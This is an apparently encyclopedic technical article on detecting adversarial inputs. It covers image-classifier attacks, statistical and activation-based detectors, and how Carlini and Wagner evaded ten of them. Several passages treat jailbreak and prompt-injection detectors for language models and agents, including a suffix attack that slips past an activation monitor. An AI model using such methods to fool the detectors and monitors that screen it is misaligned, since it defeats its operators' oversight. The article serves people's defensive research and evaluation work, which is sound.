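# Detecting adversarial inputs: statistical fingerprints, model disagreement and anomalous activations

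## What a detector of adversarial inputs does and how it is judged

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or composed to make an AI system err. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that recognised the original gives the altered version a wrong label. An attacker can also add a string of odd characters after a text request to get a chatbot to answer what it would otherwise refuse. A detector of adversarial inputs scores each incoming input and flags it if the score passes a threshold, so that the system can hold back its normal answer. Researchers first built detectors for image classifiers, around 2016, and later for language models, the systems behind chatbots.

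### What makes an input adversarial

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the change to an image that most increased a neural network's prediction error. They found that a hardly perceptible change could alter the label, and that the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" and moved the pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image file. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" (reported in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

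Let x be the original input (for an image, a list of numbers between 0 and 1), f(x) the label that the model gives it, and δ the perturbation, a list of changes of the same length. Provided that f(x) was correct, x + δ is an adversarial input when

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The label has to change, and the perturbation δ has to stay within the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the defender assumes an attacker will make. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

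Whether a change to an input counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. An image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. A common budget for changing it is 8/255, or about 0.03, in the L∞ norm. Changing every number by that much gives an L2 distance of about 1.7. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a smaller L2 distance of 1, but the L∞ distance is also 1, about thirty times the budget. Neither norm matches human perception exactly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people label about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and attributes the remaining errors to images changed so much that the original label no longer fits.

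The budget usually doesn't apply to language models, because attackers can write whatever they like. An error here means that the model answers a request it should have refused or obeys an instruction it should have ignored.

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them, producing numbers called activations. In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

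Goodfellow and colleagues traced the weakness to the weighted sums. Suppose a sum runs over n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. If an attacker raises each input with a positive weight by ε and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by εmn. This effect grows with n, and images have thousands of inputs, so small changes to each pixel can add up to a large change in the sum. That is one reason to search for traces of the perturbation in the activations.

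### The attacks that supply the test cases

Anyone who tests a detector needs adversarial inputs, and for images the usual sources are four published attacks.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, changes the image in a single step. It computes the gradient of the model's loss L, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD), the main attack in Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the image back within the perturbation budget.

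Carlini and Wagner introduced the C&W attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Given a label chosen by the attacker, it searches for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the model assign that label to the input x. The L2 version minimises ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ), where ℓ falls as the logit of the chosen class rises relative to the others, and the constant c weights ℓ against the size of the perturbation.

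AutoAttack combines four attacks in one test that needs no tuning: two versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the model without using its gradients. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that proposed robust models. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Those papers had mostly used weaker or badly tuned attacks, and testing a detector with such attacks can likewise overstate how well it works.

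### Why researchers turned to detection

The obvious remedy is a model that classifies adversarial inputs correctly. The most durable way to get one has been adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right labels for the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that researchers began trying to recognise and reject adversarial inputs because defences kept failing to classify them correctly.

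Classification under attack has improved since then, but with some loss of accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected results for 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under an L∞ budget of 8/255. Their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.44%, and the most robust model reached 75.28%. That model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so its users give up 5.9 percentage points of clean accuracy even if nobody attacks.

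A detector avoids retraining the classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the deployed classifier stays unchanged and the detector only decides whether the system should answer or refuse. Refused inputs go to a fallback such as human review. The detector does not need the correct label, but every clean input it refuses is one the system fails to serve. Wrongly refusing 5% of clean images reduces performance on ordinary traffic by about as much as the accuracy loss of Bunzel's most robust model.

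### Score, threshold and flag

Almost all detectors assign each input x a score s(x), with higher values meaning more suspicious, and flag the input when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, the operator chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate α, runs the detector on a set of clean inputs, and picks the score that only a share α of them exceed. With 1,000 clean inputs and α = 5%, 50 inputs score above τ. Setting the threshold requires no adversarial inputs. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the threshold of its image detector on clean development images with α = 2%.

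Scores come from three main sources:

- Statistics of the input or of its activations. A short list of such statistics, meant to differ between clean and adversarial inputs, serves as a fingerprint.
- Disagreement, meaning the difference between the answers of several models, or of one model to several altered copies of the input.
- Distance between the input's activations and those that normal inputs produce.

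Detectors also differ in their training data. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes a division used in earlier surveys between supervised detectors, which learn from examples of attacks, and unsupervised detectors, which learn only from normal data. Supervised detectors can learn the signs of specific attacks, but they may recognise only the attacks in their training set.

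A detector's raw score means little by itself. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (unauthorised instructions inserted into a language model's input), reports results from training one detector five times, changing only the random seed. The threshold that best balanced precision and recall on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

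A threshold also keeps its intended false alarm rate only on the kind of clean data used to set it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce answers it would normally refuse. They set thresholds for α = 5% on 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real-user prompts, depending on the language model. Real users write more varied and unusual prompts than the people who compile instruction sets. When the researchers set the thresholds on real-user prompts instead, the false alarm rate fell close to 5%, but MTK missed many attacks it had previously caught.

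### Measures of success

The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a true-positive rate of 100%. The true-positive rate also depends on which attacks are counted. Zhang and colleagues count only perturbed images that changed the classifier's label, which fits the definition above because an image that the model still labels correctly has not fooled it.

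Many studies combine both rates into a single number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUROC requires no threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to what a deployed one will catch. For example, a detector that gives every adversarial input the same score, higher than 92% of clean inputs and lower than the other 8%, has an AUROC of 0.92. But an operator who tolerates only 5% false positives has to set the threshold above that score, so the detector will miss every adversarial input.

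Something close to this happens in practice. One family of jailbreaks, SAA, wraps a harmful request in a template and adds an optimised suffix. When Tehabsim and colleagues used MTK to screen inputs to the language model Llama-3, its AUROC on this family was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of the attacks with the false-positive rate limited to 5%. On the older Llama-2, the share caught rose from 11.4% to 100% as the actual false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attack prompts had nearly identical scores just under the threshold. With the limit lowered to 1%, none of the four detectors that read the models' internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families in the study, although the average AUROC reached 0.962.

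The true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is therefore more informative. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, uses a false-positive rate of 1% because a system that screens everything an AI agent reads will encounter harmless text far more often than attacks. This figure can still overstate a detector's performance, because the evaluation sets the threshold for 1% on the same harmless texts it uses for testing, while an operator would have to set it in advance.

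### When attacks are rare

The rarer attacks are, the lower a detector's false-positive rate must be. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 adversarial inputs and 49,995 of the 999,900 clean ones, so about 0.2% of its 50,090 flags are correct.

The general formula for this share, called precision, is

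precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where π is the share of adversarial inputs in the traffic, and TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. With π = 0.0001 and the true-positive rate held at 95%, which is generous, since a stricter threshold normally catches less, the numbers run as follows.

| False-positive rate | Real attacks flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
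|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Test sets hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. If half the inputs are adversarial, the same detector at 5% false positives has a precision of 95%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the records of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail and payment services. In the test sets that mixed normal samples with attacks or anomalies, the latter made up 16% to 86% of the samples. They then calculated how one of their own detectors, with a respectable AUROC of 0.879, would perform if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. Its precision would be 0.076, or about twelve false alerts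 for every true one. That precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending only on how many of the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks.

### What the attacker knows

These rates also depend on what the attacker knows about the detector. Researchers distinguish three levels of knowledge, which Carlini and Wagner used to evaluate ten detectors in 2017.

An unaware attacker does not know that the model has a detector. A partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how it was trained, but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and find inputs that fool it. Those inputs may also fool the real detector, since adversarial inputs often transfer between models. A fully informed attacker knows everything about the detector, including its parameters, and searches for an input that fools both the model and the detector,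 for example by adding the detector's score to the quantity that the C&W attack minimises. "Informed attacker", without a qualifier, means any attacker who knows the detector and tries to fool it. Many papers call such an attacker "adaptive" or "white-box", but "white-box" often refers to knowledge of the classifier alone. Aldahdooh and colleagues therefore classify the attacker's knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of the detector.

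A detector should at least catch attackers who are unaware of it. Testing it against informed attackers is much harder to do well, because an attack can fail either because no evading input exists within the budget or because the search went wrong. Croce and Hein describe an image classifier whose logits were so large that the gradients vanished almost everywhere. This left PGD with no direction to follow, so the model looked robust. Dividing the logits by a constant changed none of the model's labels but made the attack far more effective. *Learning to Verify* (2026) asks evaluators to attack each detector directly, check that the perturbations stay within the budget, and report how often the attack succeeds, so that a detector doesn't look robust only because the attack was weak.

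Many evaluations don't test detectors against attackers who adapt to them. Only one of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited did so. Their own experiments, like those of Tehabsim and colleagues, also assume that the attacker is unaware of the detector, so the low detection rates and large numbers of false alerts described above occurred without anyone trying to evade the detectors.

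### Unusual inputs and openly harmful requests

Two other kinds of input are easy to confuse with adversarial ones. An unusual input, such as a photograph taken in thick fog, differs from the model's training data, but nobody built it to cause an error, and the model may handle it well. An openly harmful request, such as a demand for instructions to make a weapon, may come from someone with bad intentions, but it contains no trick, and a well-trained model correctly refuses it.

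Detectors often flag inputs because they are unusual. One simple detector for text measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts the words in a passage. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, with false positives limited to 5%, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four language models because the suffixes look like gibberish. Averaged over all twelve families of jailbreaks, many of them in fluent prose, it caught between 12% and 25%. Detectors can also mistake a harmless prompt for an attack because of its topic. *PIDS-Bench* tests for this with 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss security, prompt injection or system instructions in the vocabulary of an attack.

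Harmfulness and adversarial construction can even move a detector's score in opposite directions. Tehabsim and colleagues ran 850 different harmful requests in the SAA template, each with and without its suffix. With Llama-3, MTK flagged 96.9% of the requests without the suffix and 0.7% of those with it. With Mistral, it flagged nearly all of both. MTK's score measures how far a prompt departs, in any direction, from the usual pattern of harmless prompts, not how malicious it is. On Llama-3, a test using only plain harmful requests would have suggested that MTK was excellent at catching these attacks, when it missed almost all of them.

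## The first statistical tests and their re-examination, 2016–2017

The first detectors were based on the assumption that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, the part of the space of all possible pixel values that natural images occupy. This part is tiny, since almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like static. The assumption seemed plausible because an adversarial perturbation changes a model's answer without changing what a person sees, which suggested that it moves the image in directions that natural images do not take. If this were true, some statistic should separate adversarial images from natural ones whatever the attack, and several groups reported finding one in 2016 and 2017. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) built two such detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these defences and evaded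 all of them.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

### Principal components of the pixels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. For images, the first component is the pixel pattern that accounts for the largest share of the variation between images, the second accounts for the largest share of what remains, and so on. PCA produces as many components as there are numbers in each image, which is 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The last components are patterns that natural images hardly contain.

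Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for perturbations in these last components. They first subtracted the average training image from the input x and then computed

z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x,

where the columns of U are the components and Σ holds the variance of the training images along each one. Each entry of z is the amount of one component in the image, divided by the standard deviation of that amount across the training images. The detector's score is the variance of the late entries of z, from the 700th onward for MNIST and from the 2,500th onward for CIFAR-10.

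The division makes the score very sensitive. If natural images have a standard deviation of only 0.001 along some late component, a perturbation that adds 0.01 in that direction moves the entry by ten standard deviations, although nobody could see the change.

The AUROC against FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, was 1.00 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (a set of small photographs). Against an attack that takes many small steps, it was still 1.00 on MNIST but fell to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, every FGSM image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations above the clean average. A gap that large is reason to suspect that something is odd about the data.

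Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector, using an attack that had to keep the score within one standard deviation of the average for clean images. The attack found no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92% of CIFAR-10 images. They still warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely, and suggested combining several detectors.

### Statistics of filter outputs

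In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, Li and Li (2016) applied PCA to activations from a late layer of the image classifier VGG. They compared 50,000 photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet collection with 4,000 adversarial versions. Along the last principal components, some adversarial images lay 5 or 10 standard deviations from the average. A classifier using only these components distinguished the two groups with over 99% accuracy.

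They discarded it anyway because the last components contribute almost nothing to the model's answer, so an attacker who knew of the detector could erase the traces there without weakening the attack. The same objection applies to Hendrycks and Gimpel's score.

Their replacement uses convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image and produce one activation per filter at each position. A single image therefore yields hundreds or thousands of numbers per filter, enough to describe as a distribution. For each filter, Li and Li recorded the minimum, the maximum, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and a summary of the PCA coefficients, which together form an early statistical fingerprint.

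A chain of classifiers then reads the fingerprint. The first one sees statistics from the first convolutional layer and clears the inputs that look plainly normal. The rest go on to the next classifier, which also sees the second layer, and so on. The chain flags an input only if no stage clears it, so the rates of the stages multiply:

TPR = t₁ · t₂ · … · t_K and FPR = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_K,

where tᵢ and fᵢ are the shares of adversarial and clean inputs reaching stage i that the stage passes on. If each of nine stages passes on 98% of the adversarial inputs and half of the clean ones, the chain catches about 83% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.2% of clean inputs.

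The chain reached an accuracy of 83.4% with the classifier AlexNet and 90.7% with VGG-16 on adversarial images made with the method that Szegedy and colleagues had used. Li and Li expected it to resist informed attackers because minima, maxima and percentiles give an attack no smooth gradient to follow. They also found that averaging each pixel with its neighbours in three-by-three blocks undid much of the attack's effect. After this blur, the correct label was among the model's top five for 73.0% of the adversarial images, compared with 86.5% for the unaltered originals.

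### Testing a batch

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a general argument that statistical tests should detect adversarial inputs. They reasoned that if these inputs followed the same distribution as the training data, a model that had learned this distribution would classify them correctly. Because the model misclassifies them, the distributions must differ, and a statistical test should reveal the difference. But models also misclassify some ordinary test images from the distribution they have learned, so misclassification alone doesn't show that the distributions differ. The argument also doesn't establish how large the difference is, and so how much data a test needs.

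Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of inputs by means of a similarity function k. The usual choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones. For a reference set X of clean inputs and a set Y under test,

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y).

The first two terms measure how similar the members of each set are to one another, and the last measures similarity across the sets. If both sets come from the same source, these similarities match and the terms roughly cancel. To find out how large the MMD gets by chance, Grosse and colleagues recomputed it on 10,000 random resamplings of the data. They concluded that the sets differed if fewer than 5% of the resamplings gave a value at least as large as the original.

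The formula also shows why such a test is applied to a batch rather than a single image. With only one image in Y, there are no pairs within Y to compare, so the image affects the result only through its average similarity to the clean set. That similarity varies a lot among natural images. For example, a sloppily written 7 may be less typical than a neat 7 with a perturbation. Over many images these differences average out, and a consistent shift becomes visible, but the result doesn't identify which images in the batch are adversarial.

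On MNIST, the test detected the difference in all 200 repetitions with just 50 FGSM images. It needed 100 images from JSMA, an attack that changes only a few influential pixels. When the target was a decision tree, an attack that changed one pixel on average escaped detection even with 500 images. Mixing clean images into the batch weakened the test further. The test also responded to harmless changes. Mirrored digits had an MMD of 0.306 from the training data, slightly more than the 0.281 of FGSM images with a budget of 0.07.

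### Networks trained on attacks

Grosse and colleagues gave the model an extra class so that it could judge single inputs. A digit classifier with ten outputs, for example, gets an eleventh for adversarial images. They generated adversarial images against an ordinary model and trained a new one on two parts clean images to one part adversarial. On MNIST, the new model put more than 99.7% of FGSM images and 83.8% of JSMA images into the extra class. It also put about 0.5% of clean digits there, and accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

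Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to sort images into clean and adversarial. They reported an accuracy of over 99% and said that the detector was hard to evade with a second round of attacks aimed at it. They also found that a detector trained on one type of attack may not recognise another, a weakness that the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) singles out. Grosse and colleagues' model trained on FGSM images, for example, caught only 9.6% of JSMA images, although their model trained on JSMA images caught 96.6% of FGSM images at a budget of 0.275.

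Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to one of the classifier's layers. The detector takes that layer's activations as input and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. They trained the classifier first, froze it, and then trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% for those that pushed it below 10%. Guessing would give 50%. Attaching the detector to a middle layer worked best for most attacks.

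The detectors generalised mostly from strong attacks to similar or weaker ones. Metzen and colleagues took this to mean that the attacks they tested generate perturbations in a fairly regular way. They added that an attack that generates them more randomly might be harder to detect.

Against an informed attacker, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Metzen and colleagues then trained the detector against attacks of this kind, recomputing them as the detector changed, and its accuracy stayed above 70%. That was more encouraging, but the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

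### Density and uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues wanted a detector that needed no knowledge of the attack's method. They reasoned that an image which the model wrongly labels "cat" should look unusual among the cats in the training data. The comparison uses φ(x), the activations of the last hidden layer, because deeper layers tend to arrange the classes more simply than pixels do. If the model gives x the label t, and X_t is the set of training images of class t, the density score is

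K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over all xᵢ in X_t.

An image with many close neighbours in its supposed class gets a high value, and a low value is suspicious. The constant σ determines how near a neighbour must be to count as close. Detectors from 2018 onward built on this idea, using other measures of distance between activations.

Density misses an adversarial image that lies close to the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added a measure of the model's uncertainty. It relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Keeping dropout on after training makes the model's answers vary from run to run. Feinman and colleagues ran each image 50 times, which gave 50 lists of class probabilities y₁, y₂, …, and calculated

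U(x) = mean(yᵢ · yᵢ) − ȳ · ȳ,

where ȳ is the average list and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If all runs agree, U is 0. If half of them give a two-class answer of (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A simple classifier that combined both scores had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST and between 0.85 and 0.93 across the tasks in the study. The clean inputs in these tests included images with random noise, so the detector could not succeed just by detecting noise.

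### Ten defences under stronger attacks

Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten defences from seven papers. Nine appear above, counting Li and Li's blur as a separate defence. The tenth, by Bhagoji and colleagues, trains the classifier on only the first few principal components, so that an attacker can't use the rest. Carlini and Wagner reimplemented the seven defences that had no public code.

They attacked all of them with the C&W attack, first as an unaware attacker, then as a fully informed one and, where it made sense, as a partly informed one. Besides the detection rate, they measured the mean L2 distance between the original and the adversarial image, because a useful defence should at least force the attacker to make larger changes. Without a defence, the mean distance on MNIST was 2.05.

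| Defence | Result against an unaware attacker | Result against an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | 98.5% caught on MNIST | Distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | 98% accuracy on MNIST | Distance rises from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | 81% caught at 28% false positives on CIFAR-10 | Distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
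| Late pixel components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | Works on MNIST, no signal on CIFAR-10 | Evaded on MNIST |
| First components only (Bhagoji and colleagues) | Not tested separately | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Filter statistics, first stage (Li and Li) | 62% caught at 37% false positives on MNIST, 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10 | Already ineffective |
| Blur (Li and Li) | 80% of minimal attacks undone | No increase in distance |
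| MMD test (Grosse and colleagues) | No difference found with 100 MNIST or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Already ineffective |
| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Distance rises from 2.05 to 3.81 on MNIST |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Distance rises from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |

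Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them. Carlini and Wagner's reimplementation of the detector by Metzen and colleagues recognised 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, so a bad copy does not explain its weaker results against the C&W attack, where it caught 81% of adversarial images with a 28% false positive rate. The detectors that used an extra class or a separate network did very well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, which their inventors had not claimed to protect, they wrongly flagged 40% of clean images when catching 70% of attacks.

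An informed attacker optimises the image against the model and the detector together, which defeated the defences that had survived so far. On MNIST, the attack on the extra class succeeded every time, with only about 10% more distortion than against an unprotected model. Metzen and colleagues' detector increased the distortion needed by 34%, but the starting distance was so small that the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals. Only the density and dropout tests forced changes that people might begin to notice, and they did so only on MNIST.

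Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained one protected model on each half, and attacked one using only knowledge of the other. Against the extra-class defence, 98% of the attacks succeeded, the same share as without a defence, and the mean distance rose from 5.1 to 5.3. Against the density score, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge.

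The dropout detector held up best, still catching 60% of the images when the first informed attack on it failed. Carlini and Wagner found that their search was poorly set up for this defence, reformulated it, and then succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. Hendrycks and Gimpel had stopped testing their own detector after their search found no adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner found some by confining the perturbation to the earlier components, which that detector's score ignores.

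### By-products of data and attacks

Several of the traces turned out to have little to do with whether an image was adversarial. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels at the edge are almost always 0. The last 74 principal components mainly describe these edge pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. Dividing by so small a number turns even a slight change at the edge into an enormous score, which explains the 10 billion standard deviations. An attacker can avoid the high score by leaving the edge pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no difference between clean images and those from their attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel had obtained their AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10 with a different attack.

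The density score's failure on CIFAR-10 was more surprising, because the adversarial version had a higher density than the original for 80% of the test images. The activations for these adversarial images were closer to those of the wrong class's training examples than the originals' activations were to those of the right class. The idea that adversarial images must lie in sparsely populated regions of this layer's activation space was therefore wrong for this attack.

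Signs in the model's output were just as fragile. Li and Li had noticed that a normal ImageNet photograph has on average about one class with a logit above 20, whereas only about 1% of adversarial images have any. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial images can often be detected by the model's lower confidence in them, if the attack stops as soon as the wrong class reaches a probability of about 50%. Both signs depend on when the attack stops, and the C&W attack lets the attacker set how confident the wrong answer should be. Hendrycks and Gimpel also made adversarial images with an ordinary spread of probabilities in 83% of attempts, although the mean L2 distance rose from 0.43 to 1.38.

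Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from natural ones. This covered only the properties proposed by 2017, and researchers kept looking for others, for instance in the frequency spectra of images. But a measurable difference between clean images and the output of one attack was no longer good evidence that a general detector would work, since the difference might disappear under a different attack or once an attacker had a reason to remove it.

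### Recommendations for testing

The evaluation led to five recommendations, most of which the original papers had not followed:

- Use the strongest known attacks. FGSM's inventors designed it to show how linear neural networks are, and most detectors that catch it fail against better attacks.
- Show that a serious attempt by an informed attacker fails.
- Report true- and false-positive rates, including the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. An accuracy of 60% can describe a detector that never raises a false alarm or one that is useless.
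- Test on more than MNIST. Density was among the best defences on the digits and worthless on CIFAR-10.
- Publish the code.

Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction. With dropout on, attackers don't know which version of the network will process the image, so they have to fool nearly all versions, which is about as hard as fooling a model whose parameters are unknown. Detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst. If an attacker can fool one network, there is little reason to expect a second one trained in the same way to resist.

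### Batch tests since 2017

The MMD test had failed on 10,000 images at once, and Carlini and Wagner argued that statistical tests would need significant changes to be useful. The main change was to compare activations instead of pixels. SAMMD, a method from 2021, applies the MMD to the classifier's features. It works but needs large batches. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that SAMMD's detection rate fell from 91% with 100 adversarial images to 59% with 20.

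They attribute this to what the MMD measures. It responds mainly to a shift in the average of the features, while adversarial images often differ in how widely their features spread. USAD, published in June 2026, therefore replaces the MMD of the features with two other statistics. The variance discrepancy compares the spread of the two sets. With the similarity function k from above, applied to features, the spread of a set is

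V = 1 − mean k(x, x′),

which is small if its members resemble one another, and the statistic is the squared difference between the spreads of the clean set and the batch. The other statistic measures instability. It adds random noise to each image several times, records how the features vary together across the noisy copies, and compares these patterns between the two sets. USAD combines both statistics, taking into account how strongly they are correlated on clean data.

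The threshold comes from randomly reshuffling the clean set and the batch. If the clean set represents normal traffic, this guarantees that the test flags at most a fraction α of clean batches. With α = 5%, USAD detected nearly every batch of ten CIFAR-10 images that PGD had altered within a budget of 4/255, while SAMMD detected 29%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested informed attackers, who try to fool the classifier while keeping the test statistic low. With ten images, the variance discrepancy on its own fell from 100% to 19%, while USAD fell to 82% and recovered to 99.8% with 20 images. USAD did much better than the MMD test of 2017, but Zhou and colleagues were attacking their own method, and several of the results above show that surviving one attack is weak evidence of robustness.

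Like the original test, USAD detects any difference that affects its statistics, so a harmless change in the kind of images users send can also trigger it. Its power also still depends on the share of images in the batch that are adversarial. USAD detected 90% of batches of 50 when 40% of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 20% were. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, as in the earlier example, only about one in 200 batches of 50 contains an adversarial input, and nearly always just one. A million inputs would make 20,000 batches, and at α = 5% the test could raise up to about 1,000 false alarms. Batch tests are therefore useful against attackers who send many adversarial inputs close together, but offer little protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

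## Disagreement between models or between copies of an input, from 2017

The dropout test, which held up best in Carlini and Wagner's evaluation, compared a network's outputs for the same image over many runs. From 2017, several groups built other detectors based on disagreement between outputs. They reasoned that an attacker fits a perturbation to one model and to exact pixel values, so another model, or the same model given a cleaned copy of the image, should respond to it differently. An unaltered photograph of a dog should be labeled "dog" every time.

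Adversarial inputs tend to transfer between models, which limits what any detector based on disagreement can catch, because models that make the same mistake do not disagree. Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, measured transfer by attacking a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and passing the altered images to five classifiers of a different design, ResNet. Between 35% and 44% of the FGSM images got the same wrong label from a given ResNet, as did 12% to 17% of the PGD images. Transfer was usually rarer when the attacker had chosen the wrong label in advance. When the attacker chose the label that the DenseNet considered least likely, the L2 version of the C&W attack transferred in at most 3% of cases, and a version that changes as few pixels as possible transferred in 6% to 12%.

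### Comparing an image with its cleaned copies

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) compared a classifier's output for an image with its outputs for simplified copies of that image, made by operations they call squeezers.

One squeezer reduces the colour depth. To keep i bits per colour channel, it replaces each pixel value v, between 0 and 1, with

round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1).

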